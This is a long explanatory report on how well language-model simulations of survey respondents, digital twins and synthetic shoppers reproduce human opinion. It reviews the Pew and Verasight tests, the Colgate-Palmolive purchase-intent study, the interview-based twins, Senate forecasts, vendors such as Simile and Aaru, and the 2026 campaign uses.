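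Models have since become more consistent. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples for comparison. The synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but did not improve comparably at reproducing people's answers. A company that checks a simulation by running it twice could therefore get the same wrong answer both times and trust it.

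Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the facts given to models about each respondent, without rewording them, could still move the overall result by ten points or more. Accuracy also fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. These are the people pollsters find hardest to reach, and for whom a simulation would be most useful.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that combines 20 datasets on subjects from moral decisions to economic choices. The best model tested scored 40.8 out of 100. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason did not help, and models had particular difficulty with specific demographic groups. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions that divide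 people, as most opinion poll questions do.

### Pew's digital twins

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues at Pew (2026) compared synthetic surveys with high-quality polls of real people. The synthetic respondents were digital twins, which are based on more than a few demographic traits. They still estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter on overall accuracy, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

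The errors about Republicans are a particular problem for political targeting, because party is the trait most likely to be useful for it. Verasight's earlier studies suggest how large such errors can be. In the first, Morris and colleagues described 1,500 real respondents to GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and compared its answers with theirs. Its estimate of President Trump's approval rating was off by about four points overall, but its estimates of Black and Hispanic respondents' opinions were off by roughly 15 points on average. For some small groups the error reached 30 points. The model also predicted that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. On a new question, about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes, it put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

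Giving the model more information about each person did not reliably improve its predictions. For Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the researchers switched to GPT-5 and added people's voting history and their view of Trump's tariffs. According to a summary by Morris and colleagues, predictions of the midterm vote improved, but predictions of Trump's approval rating got worse. Unlike an ordinary regression, a language model isn't fitted to the survey's data to estimate how strongly each trait predicts the answer, so it can give a new fact too much weight.

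Answers to political questions are probably the easiest for language models to predict. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* used a survey of 2,000 adults that also covered health care, education and technology. Across 52 questions, GPT-5.2's estimate of the share of people choosing each answer was off by 14.5 percentage points on average. That figure excludes questions that allowed several answers, because the model did so badly on them. It almost never selected some options that more than 5% of people had chosen.

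### How a simulation can exaggerate one difference and erase another

Pew's two findings about groups and near-universal answers can both occur in one survey, although they seem to conflict because groups can't differ much if simulated people nearly all agree. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* shows how this happens in its detailed results from the 2,000-person survey.

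One question asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market. Of the real people surveyed, 43% chose "somewhat important", but every simulated person did, regardless of age, income, party or race. The simulation therefore missed some real differences between groups. For example, 26% of real Democrats called a degree extremely important, compared with 16% of Republicans.

A question about how often people had found it easy to get health care in the previous six months produced both errors at once.

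| Group and answer | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $50,000, "usually" | 33% | 0% |
| Income over $150,000, "usually" | 34% | 96% |
| Aged 18 to 29, "always" | 27% | 0% |
| Aged 65 and over, "always" | 67% | 0% |

The model turned a one-point gap between rich and poor into a 96-point gap. It also eliminated a 40-point gap between old and young, because none of its simulated people answered "always". Combining "always" and "usually" gives an actual income gap of 11 points (73% of the poorest group and 84% of the richest), which the simulation still exaggerates almost ninefold. The model's answers seem to reflect a stereotype about money and health care, and not the much easier access reported by Americans over 65, nearly all of whom have public insurance through Medicare.

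The likely cause is that each simulated person had to give a single answer. Real people with identical profiles give a mixture of answers, because they differ in ways that no profile records. A model that has to choose one answer tends to choose the most likely one for that profile every time. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another would say yes to a question. A model that estimates both figures correctly but always gives the more likely answer would produce 100% and 0%, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the true figures were 70% and 55%, both groups would come out at 100% and the 15-point gap would disappear. Near-unanimous answers and exaggerated differences can therefore have the same cause.

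The remedy is to ask the model for the probability of each answer and average them. In the example this gives 55% and 45%, which is correct. But this method can understate differences between groups if the model's estimates are too close to 50%. If it reports 60% for a group whose true figure is 80%, and 40% for one whose true figure is 20%, a gap of 60 points shrinks to 20. Verasight asked for probabilities in its Senate test and found compressed differences.

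The subject of the questions, as well as the answer format, may explain why Pew and Verasight disagree. Familiar group divides in voting appear often in a model's training text, but on less familiar questions the model relies on stereotypes. The errors of the models that Ratto tested also depended on the subject. The models exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race, and erased others in people's reports of access to services and other everyday experiences. Their answers were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. To separate the effect of the answer format from that of the subject, a researcher would need to put the same questions to the same profiles in both formats.

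### A simulated poll made from census records

The profiles themselves can also push groups together. Morris and colleagues describe a simulation, which they named THESEUS, that they designed to give the method its best chance. It worked in five steps:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records, so that each simulated person had a real person's combination of age, sex, race, education, income and location.
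2. They added facts about the local area, such as its median income and its vote in 2020.
3. They filled in political traits that the census doesn't ask about, including party, ideology and 2024 vote. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews predicted these from the person's demographic traits and location.
4. They gave each profile to GPT-5.4 and asked for the probability of each answer to 16 questions.
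5. They weighted the results, as a pollster would, to match the population.

The average error was 6.6 points, far better than in the general survey. It varied a great deal between questions.

| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| High-skill immigration | 4.1 |
| Value of the military operation in Iran | 4.6 |
| Tariffs | 5.3 |
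| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Choices in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about US strikes in Venezuela | 12.8 |

Even a perfect poll of 1,000 people would have some error, because chance affects who takes part. To measure this error, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from the real interviews and compared their answers with the full set. The simulation's error on the first two questions was close to this sampling error.

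The simulation had a good deal of help with these questions. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and vote for Congress, and the simulated sample was weighted to match the overall mix of political traits in the same interviews that supplied the correct answers. The prompt also gave the model approximate rates of "don't know" answers, from 2–5% on familiar questions to 18–35% on obscure ones. A campaign could do all of this too, but Morris and colleagues put the cost of the 15,000 interviews at $65,000 to $70,000. The campaign would save money only if it then asked the simulation many new questions, and the simulation did worst on less familiar questions.

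The simulation's errors about groups were larger than its overall errors, because overstating support in one group and understating it in another cancel out in the total. Errors by race and age were mostly in the high single digits, while errors by party were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulation put both Democrats and Republicans too close to an even split, making Democrats less liberal and Republicans less conservative than they are. Morris and colleagues call this surprising, since the simulation did not make this error for other groups that lean heavily one way, such as Black voters.

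The third step probably explains at least part of the puzzle. The researchers predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, each from demographic traits and location. For example, middle-aged men in a particular suburb might be equally likely to be Democrats or Republicans and nearly always vote for their own party. If party and past vote are drawn separately, half of the simulated Democrats among them will have voted for Trump. A language model that answers perfectly for each profile will put both parties near 50%. This problem doesn't affect demographic groups, because each person's age, race and education come from the same census record.

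Morris and colleagues did check the predicted traits, and found an average error of 3.6 points. They attribute the remaining 3 points of the total error to the language model. But they compared only the national distribution of each trait with real polls, and those distributions can all be right even when each trait is drawn separately. More of the error about parties may therefore come from the profiles, and less from the language model, than they estimate. A digital twin built from one person's own answers would not have this fault, which is another possible reason why Pew's groups came out too far apart while the groups here came out too close together.

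Three changes to the method brought little or no benefit. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude left the overall error about the same, so the two models seem to share many mistakes. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse. The news brief included an estimate of national opinion, and the simulated people's answers all moved towards it, which reduced the differences between them.

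Two changes did help. Having the model reason through each profile before answering cut the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The other was to ask the model directly what share of the country would give each answer, and then move the simulated result halfway towards that figure. This helped most with questions about recent events. It also means part of the final estimate no longer comes from simulated people, which Vivalt's forecasts of economics experiments didn't use at all.

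### Fourteen Senate races

Most tests of simulated opinion are backtests, which compare a model's answers with results that already existed when its developers trained it. A good score could therefore come from memorized results. A researcher who knows the right answer can also keep adjusting the prompt until the simulation gives it. Even an honest researcher may do this, because it is natural to look for faults only when the result is wrong.

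Verasight avoided both problems by predicting elections that had not yet happened. It drew its 1,000 profiles for each state from a table adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. It then asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol how likely each simulated person was to vote for each candidate. It froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day and later checked both them and the polling averages from the same date against the preliminary results.

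The errors are in the margin between the two main candidates, so an error of 8 points means giving one candidate 4 points too many and the other 4 too few.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Typical error with that lean removed | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

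The third row can be calculated from the first two, because the square of the root-mean-square error equals the square of the average lean plus the square of what remains. For the simulated voters, 8.3² − 5.7² is about 6.0². About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the methods comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans. The simulation was only slightly worse than the polls at telling one state from another.

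*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls in general also mostly understated the Democrats' advantage, though they got the direction of the election right. The simulation may have understated it by more because its profiles started from the 2024 electorate, and voters moved towards the Democrats in 2026. A profile records how someone voted last time, so the model has to infer from other information whether that person has changed their mind.

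Fourteen races are too few to establish how the methods compare in general. The methods differed by only one race in the number of winners they predicted, and because all 14 elections took place on the same day, one national swing affected the accuracy of every forecast. In another year, the simulation's lean might make its forecasts more accurate. The test does show that a carefully built simulation with a leading model failed to beat ordinary polls on the kind of question that suits it best. The simulation also depended on interviews with people, which Pew used to get its figures for party identification.

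Verasight compared differences between groups of simulated voters with those in the CNN Voter Poll. The correlation between the simulated and real differences was 0.79. The model mostly predicted correctly which way each group leaned, but it made the differences too small. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because many American voting divides change slowly, so a table of how the same groups voted in 2024 would probably also get most of the directions right.

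The errors were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Profiles are least useful for predicting how these groups will vote. Campaigns spend much of their money trying to persuade independents and turn out people who don't always vote, so the simulation was least accurate about the people a campaign would most want to understand.

### Correcting the answers with a small human sample

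The main repair is to interview a small number of real people and use them to measure the simulation's error. Slides from the National Academies illustrate it with 100 human answers and 10,000 simulated ones. In symbols, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for a person with traits *x*, *y* is a real person's answer, *N* is the number of simulated people and *n* the number of real ones. The first term is the simulated average. The second is the average difference between what the real people said and what the model predicted for those same people.

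Suppose that 62% of the 10,000 simulated people support a policy. The model predicted that 60% of the 100 real people would support it, but only 50% do. The model is therefore about 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 52%. This correction works even if nobody knows why the model is wrong, as long as the 100 people are a random sample of the population being studied and answer the same question as the simulated people.

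*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on two surveys with questions about nutrition, politics and economics. Simulated answers alone had biases of 24% to 86%, and the correction reduced the bias to below 5%. The paper also compared ways to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its results. Researchers commonly use all the answers for fine-tuning, but estimates were much better when most were used for the correction.

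The correction makes simulated answers trustworthy, but it saves few interviews. In the same tests it increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, so 100 interviews together with any number of simulated people were worth about 114 interviews alone. The second term of the formula depends on only *n* real people, so the saving is limited by how closely the predictions track individual answers, as it is when researchers combine predictions with human responses in an experiment. When the simulated sample is very large and the researcher gives its predictions the best possible weight, the effective sample size is

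$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real answers from person to person. A gain of 14% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. For a policy that half the population supports, 100 interviews alone have a standard error of 5 points, and the simulated answers would bring that down to 4.7. To halve the number of interviews, the correlation would have to be about 0.71. On how people vote, a model that knows their party can exceed that, as GPT-3 did, but few other questions are so predictable.

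Estimates for groups are harder to correct than the overall estimate. A single correction for the whole population removes only the average error, which can be zero even when every group's figure is wrong. If a model overstates support by 10 points among Republicans and understates it by 10 points among an equal number of Democrats, the correction changes nothing. The researcher has to calculate a separate correction for each group from interviews with its own members, who may be few. In a sample of 1,000 people of whom 120 are Black, the estimate for Black adults has a standard error of about 4.6 points without the simulation and about 4.3 points with it, assuming a 14% gain in effective sample size. The same sample might include only a dozen Black Republicans.

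## Synthetic shoppers: the Colgate-Palmolive study and digital twins

Companies that test products on simulated people need less accuracy from them than pollsters do. A toothpaste maker with 20 ideas and enough money to develop two needs to know which ideas people like best, but not what share of the public would buy each one. A simulation that rates every idea a point too low can still rank them correctly.

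The best-known test of this use comes from PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys, each about one proposed personal care product. Between 150 and 400 Americans answered each survey, 9,300 in all. Respondents looked at a slide describing the product, often with a picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. The researchers then showed the same slides to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and had the models answer as each respondent, using whatever the survey had recorded of the person's age, gender, income, region and ethnicity.

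### From a written reaction to a rating

When asked directly for a rating from 1 to 5, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly gave 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most real people chose 4 or 5. The similarity between the simulated and real distributions averaged 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Gemini, where 1 means identical. Prompts that encouraged higher ratings made the distributions slightly more realistic but made the ranking of the products worse.

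The alternative that Maier and colleagues propose, semantic similarity rating, never asks for a number. It has five steps:

1. The model, playing a shopper, writes a short reaction, such as "I'd probably buy it. I like that it's easy to use."
2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers (a vector), converts the reaction into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
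3. The embedding model does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating, which range from an unlikely purchase to a likely one.
4. The researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the reaction and each statement, which is higher the more closely their vectors point the same way.
5. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

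In symbols, the probability of rating *r* is

$$p(r) = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the similarity to the statement for that rating. Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.34, 0.38, 0.48 and 0.44. The formula gives probabilities of 0%, 9%, 18%, 41% and 32%, and an average rating of 3.95. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 15% and 25%, because to an embedding model all statements about buying something are rather alike. The researchers repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

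This raised the similarity of the distributions to 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Gemini. Part of the improvement probably comes from spreading a lukewarm reaction across several ratings instead of always turning it into a 3, just as asking for probabilities in opinion polling avoids near-unanimous answers. Having the model convert its written reaction into one number worked less well, with scores of 0.72 and 0.59.

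The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others.

### What the 90% measures

The study's main result is that synthetic shoppers achieve 90% of human test–retest reliability. The trade site PPC Land reported this as "90 accuracy" in *llms achieve 90 accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent*. But *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that the figure is neither the share of shoppers whose answers the model guessed nor the share of purchases it forecast; the products were hypothetical, and nobody bought anything.

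The figure is a ratio of two correlations. The researchers first took each product's average rating among real people and among simulated ones. Across the 57 products, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.72 for GPT-4o. A perfect 1 was out of reach because the human averages are noisy. They cluster around 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 or 0.2 points (the paper gives both figures), so a second human panel would rank the products somewhat differently. To estimate how differently, the researchers split every human panel in half at random, 2,000 times, and correlated the halves. Then they divided:

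$$\rho = \frac{\text{average correlation of simulated shoppers with half of the people}}{\text{average correlation of one half of the people with the other}}$$

The reported numbers imply that the two halves correlated at roughly 0.8.

Maier and colleagues treat the human correlation as the maximum that a simulation could achieve, but a simulation can exceed it because the second half of the people is also a noisy sample. A forecaster who knew each product's true average rating would correlate with the first half at √0.8, or about 0.89, and would score 112%. A score of 90% therefore means a correlation of about 0.8 with the true averages, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation between products. That is a good result for a method that needs no data on how people rated earlier products, but it is less impressive than 90% sounds.

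The simulated averages were also more spread out than the real ones, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a possible advantage because it makes products easier to tell apart, but a wider spread alone adds no information about which product is better.

It is less clear that the new method ranks products better than asking the models for a number. The paper's full results include tests where the models read a product description without seeing the slide.

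| Model and material | Asked for a number | Semantic similarity rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, slide | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Gemini, slide | 80.2% | 90.6% |
| Gemini, text only | 67.5% | 73.0% |

With text alone, GPT-4o ranked the products better when it simply gave a number, even though its answers were distributed nothing like people's.

### A convincing panel that ranks badly

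One of the study's experiments would have misled a company that judged a simulation by how realistic it looked. When the researchers removed all demographic details from Gemini's prompt, the distribution of answers became more realistic, with a similarity of 0.91, and the average rating across products matched the human average of 4.0. But the ranking score fell from 92% to 50% using the best set of reference statements in each case, and from 91% to 16% averaged over all six sets, as in the main results. Li and Ji found the same conflict in their climate simulations, where the most lifelike answers did not give the most accurate effects.

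Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed persona rates almost everything highly and makes too little use of the product description. Another possible reason is that each product had its own human panel. If one panel included more people who were short of money, its ratings would be lower whatever the product, and simulated shoppers with the same profiles would reproduce that. Some of the 90% might then reflect differences between the panels rather than between the products.

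A comparison with ordinary machine learning makes this plausible. The researchers trained a standard prediction program on half of the surveys, giving it people's demographic traits and each product's category, price tier and source, but not its description. It scored 65% on the other half, against 88% for GPT-4o. The language model must therefore have got useful information from the slides, but much of the ranking was predictable without them. Showing every product to the same simulated panel would separate the product's appeal from the panel's make-up.

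### Age, income and taste

Among real people, the middle-aged were more willing to buy than the young or the old. GPT-4o reproduced this pattern, while Gemini reproduced only the lower ratings among the young. Both models correctly gave lower ratings when simulating people with money problems, though GPT-4o lowered its ratings too much for one description of income that contained the words "in danger". The models did worse on gender and region, but those traits made little difference to real people's ratings. Only nine surveys recorded ethnicity, and the paper lists it among the traits whose effects the models did not consistently reproduce.

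These comparisons all average over the 57 products, so they don't show whether poorer and richer people rank the products differently. A company needs to know this to choose which products to advertise to each group.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Tastes without distinction*, using music. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as 9,249 Americans who had said in a 2012 survey which of 17 genres they liked. The simulated people liked more genres than the real respondents did. The models also caricatured the tastes of men, women and racial groups, and reproduced outdated class differences. A record company that used the simulation to choose audiences would therefore be targeting its advertising by stereotype. These models are well behind the current leaders, but Ratto found similar errors in the opinions that newer models attribute to groups.

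### Twins built from interviews

To build digital twins, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views on society. They also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They then played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

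The project became famous for one figure from the first version of its paper. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of this table shows each score divided by people's own consistency, which is also how the 85% was calculated.

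| How the answer was predicted | Correct answers | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer scores 75% on the scale used for the well-known 85% figure. Adding a demographic profile, the usual basis for silicon sampling, raised the share of correct answers by only about one percentage point. Adding interviews raised it by about ten. The twins needed surprisingly little of each transcript, and still got 67.1% of answers right with a random 80% of it removed.

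In the economic games, twins built from interviews and surveys predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Like the games, shopping involves real money, so this is a reason to be cautious about predicting purchases from what people say about themselves.

### The study behind the "funhouse mirrors"

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, describes a less favourable test. Gupta (2026) reported on it for Science News that September, in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. The twins came from a public dataset of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing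 misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The twins, mostly simulated with GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

| What the model knew about the person | Correlation with the person's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.00 | 0.629 |
| Nothing (model's own answers) | 0.08 | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.15 | 0.746 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.20 | 0.748 |

Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. On this measure, twins built from 500 answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. The correlations, averaged over 164 outcomes, are more informative because they measure whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. Changing the model and its settings, including trying GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised the correlation to 0.23 at best.

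A correlation of 0.20 is too low for twins to replace many interviews. By the formula for effective sample size in the previous section, 1,000 interviews plus an unlimited number of such twins are as informative as about 1,040 interviews alone. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that researchers have to test separately, for each quantity they want to estimate, whether twins can stand in for people.

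*AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, a summary of the study on the science news site Scimex, describes one fault as a twin answering like an average woman instead of a particular one. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers correlated less with real people's on political questions, so they would be less useful to a political campaign than to a shop.

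Park and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.64, for survey questions with ordered answers. They used a newer model and a statistic that estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually higher than the correlation between recorded answers. The difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. Their best twins were given a person's other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be little help in predicting answers about exercise.

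Another test, HugAgent, compared familiar and new questions directly. According to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about subjects such as universal health care and public surveillance. The best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 78% of the time, but predicted their answers in new hypothetical situations only 69% of the time. The people themselves were 86% consistent after two weeks. A campaign looking for persuadable people most needs to know whether someone's attitude will change, and on health care GPT-4o predicted this correctly only 49% of the time. When it did predict a change, it was right about the direction 89% of the time.

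Interviews seem to make simulated experiments somewhat more realistic. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations from demographic profiles overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for twins built from interviews and surveys. The predicted and real effects correlated at 0.92, but across only five experiments. In one experiment, the real effect was close to zero. The demographic simulations showed a significant positive effect and the survey-based twins a significant negative one, while the twins with access to the interviews correctly showed no significant effect. Park and colleagues say that effects within small subgroups need further testing.

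Predicting how opinions differ between groups may not require digital twins. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. On the kinds of opinion survey it had seen in training, it got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time. A simple statistical model based on demographics was right 77% of the time, so most of the system's accuracy came from patterns that don't require a language model.

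### The firms that sell simulated consumers

Investors have been more enthusiastic than these results might suggest. Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who worked together on the interview study, founded Simile, which sells simulated people for marketing and product research. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion and offers "agentic twins" that companies can survey instead of doing real market research. It had raised $100 million five months earlier. According to the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026), Simile aims to simulate all 8 billion people on Earth. The investment firm Greenoaks led the July round. The venture arm of CVS Health, which the site describes as an important customer, also invested. CVS Health's purchase is therefore weaker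 evidence that the product works than a purchase by a company with no stake in Simile would be.

Aaru, a rival, raised money in December 2025 at a "headline" valuation of $1 billion, according to a source cited by Peng and colleagues. Ma and colleagues report that the survey companies Qualtrics and Verasight have started experimental synthetic panels.

The academic studies don't test what Simile and Aaru sell. Peng and colleagues built their own twins, and Park's participants didn't consent to commercial use of their data, so Simile has to build its products from other data. The interview study declares its authors' interests, including shares in Simile owned by Robb Willer, who also worked on the project that predicted 70 survey experiments. The researchers collected the interview study's data and ran the first analyses before Simile existed, but made revisions afterward.

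Organisations that depend on real respondents have reported worse results. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, said in an August 2026 post quoted in the newsletter Popular AI that richer profiles made its simulated polls less accurate. Pew's digital twins also gave poor estimates of public opinion. According to the newsletter, results from the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions were more mixed, with synthetic consumers who agreed with real ones on about 79% of brand choices but were too positive about the brands and too similar to one another.

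### Screening ideas and choosing one

Maier and colleagues recommend using synthetic shoppers to screen early ideas and saving human panels for the most promising. Their result supports this use much better than it supports choosing a final product. If predicted and true appeal correlate at *r* and both follow a bell curve, the chance that the simulation puts two products in the right order is

$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

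where *d* is the true difference between the products, in standard deviations of appeal, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take *r* as 0.8, the estimate from the Colgate-Palmolive study. For two products that are two standard deviations apart, the simulation is right 97% of the time. For two that are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, it is right 59% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. Ideas that survive a screening are likely to be close together, so the simulation is least reliable where the final choice has to be made.

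When a company screens ideas with a simulation, letting a weak one through does little harm, because the human panel can still reject it after one survey. Rejecting a good idea is worse, because the company loses it without ever finding out. The company can limit this damage by keeping more ideas than it needs and by sending a few rejected ones to the human panel, which also shows how well the simulation is working.

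Human panels of the usual size can't separate close finalists either. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two products' average ratings has a standard error of 0.07 points even with 400 people rating each. In these surveys, a quarter of the standard deviation in appeal across products is at most 0.05 points. A company can halve the standard error by recruiting four times as many people, but adding simulated shoppers doesn't correct a model's error about a product.

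## Synthetic focus groups in election campaigns

Campaigns have the same reasons as companies to test ideas on simulated people, and less time for other methods. During the 2026 US midterms, Republican strategists in particular polled simulated voters and tested advertisements on them. Journalists have documented this use, but most claims about how well it worked come from the vendors and their customers.

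### What campaigns did

The most detailed account is Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026). Republicans were using Simile's rival Aaru to create pools of AI agents resembling the voters of a particular area. They polled the agents on a candidate or on President Trump's handling of an issue, and had the platform predict how voters would respond to advertisements. They also used MiroFish, which uses polling data and news stories to forecast how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, might change voters' behavior. Most of this is silicon sampling, and Axios doesn't describe simulated voters talking to one another, as they would in a synthetic focus group.

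Democrats were more cautious about AI than Republicans. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. In a March survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64% of Republican consultants said they used AI daily in their work, compared with 49% of Democrats. By June, strategists in both parties were rushing to adopt it, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *Campaigns Go All-In on AI* (2026).

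These figures cover every use of AI, so they don't show how many campaigns simulated voters. Spending records don't show this either. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, but a campaign can use a subscription to write emails. Axios doesn't name any campaign that used Aaru or MiroFish, or describe any decision that a simulation changed. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) suggests that the most important uses of AI in 2026 may stay unknown until 2027 or later. It points out that Trump's 2016 campaign publicly disdained data while relying on the data firm Cambridge Analytica.

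The Republicans who spoke to Axios said Aaru was much faster and cheaper than polling, and good at working out the makeup of an area's voters. The last point concerns the agents' profiles, which come from data on real people, and doesn't show that the agents answer as those people would.

Few figures are available for speed and price. The website AI Directory reports that the cost of running thousands of agents has fallen from hundreds of dollars to tens, and that Aaru says it can produce 5,000 responses in about two minutes. Verasight's researchers put the price of 15,000 real interviews at $65,000 to $70,000, and at that rate 5,000 interviews would cost about $22,000. But the cost of running the agents isn't what a vendor charges a campaign, and Axios gives no prices.

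Supporters also cite Aaru's forecasts of New York primaries. According to Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch*, Aaru simulated every voter in New York City's mayoral primary, nearly 2 million people, using data such as credit card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records. A good forecast of one race could be luck, and it would not show whether the agents respond to an advertisement as people do. Aaru's cofounder Ned Koh himself tells clients not to trust the company or its model.

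In Britain, the polling company Ipsos ran a trial during the 2024 general election. It was interested in undecided voters in constituencies that were too close to call, according to Research Live's *A new lens*, so it created five AI personas of such voters. It gave them campaign material and asked for their reactions. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that summaries of the televised debates had little effect, while statements from local candidates led four of the five to prefer a party they had not preferred before. However, many real voters never see the local candidates' statements that the personas were given.

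All five personas eventually voted, three of them for the candidate who won their constituency. In a close constituency, about half the voters, or more, choose someone other than the winner, so a persona that backed a loser could have been just as realistic. The result is therefore not a sign that the personas mirrored real voting, although Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* presents it as one. Ipsos itself recommends the personas mainly for early creative work.

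### Quick answers that no voter gave

*Campaigns & Elections*, an American trade magazine, has published both sides of the argument over adopting AI. *Embrace AI* (2026) argues for adoption on grounds of efficiency and cost. Other consultants expect the largest effects to be ones voters don't see. David Kanevsky, the founder of a Republican political firm, told the news site NOTUS that AI would show up in the background of campaigns rather than in their advertising.

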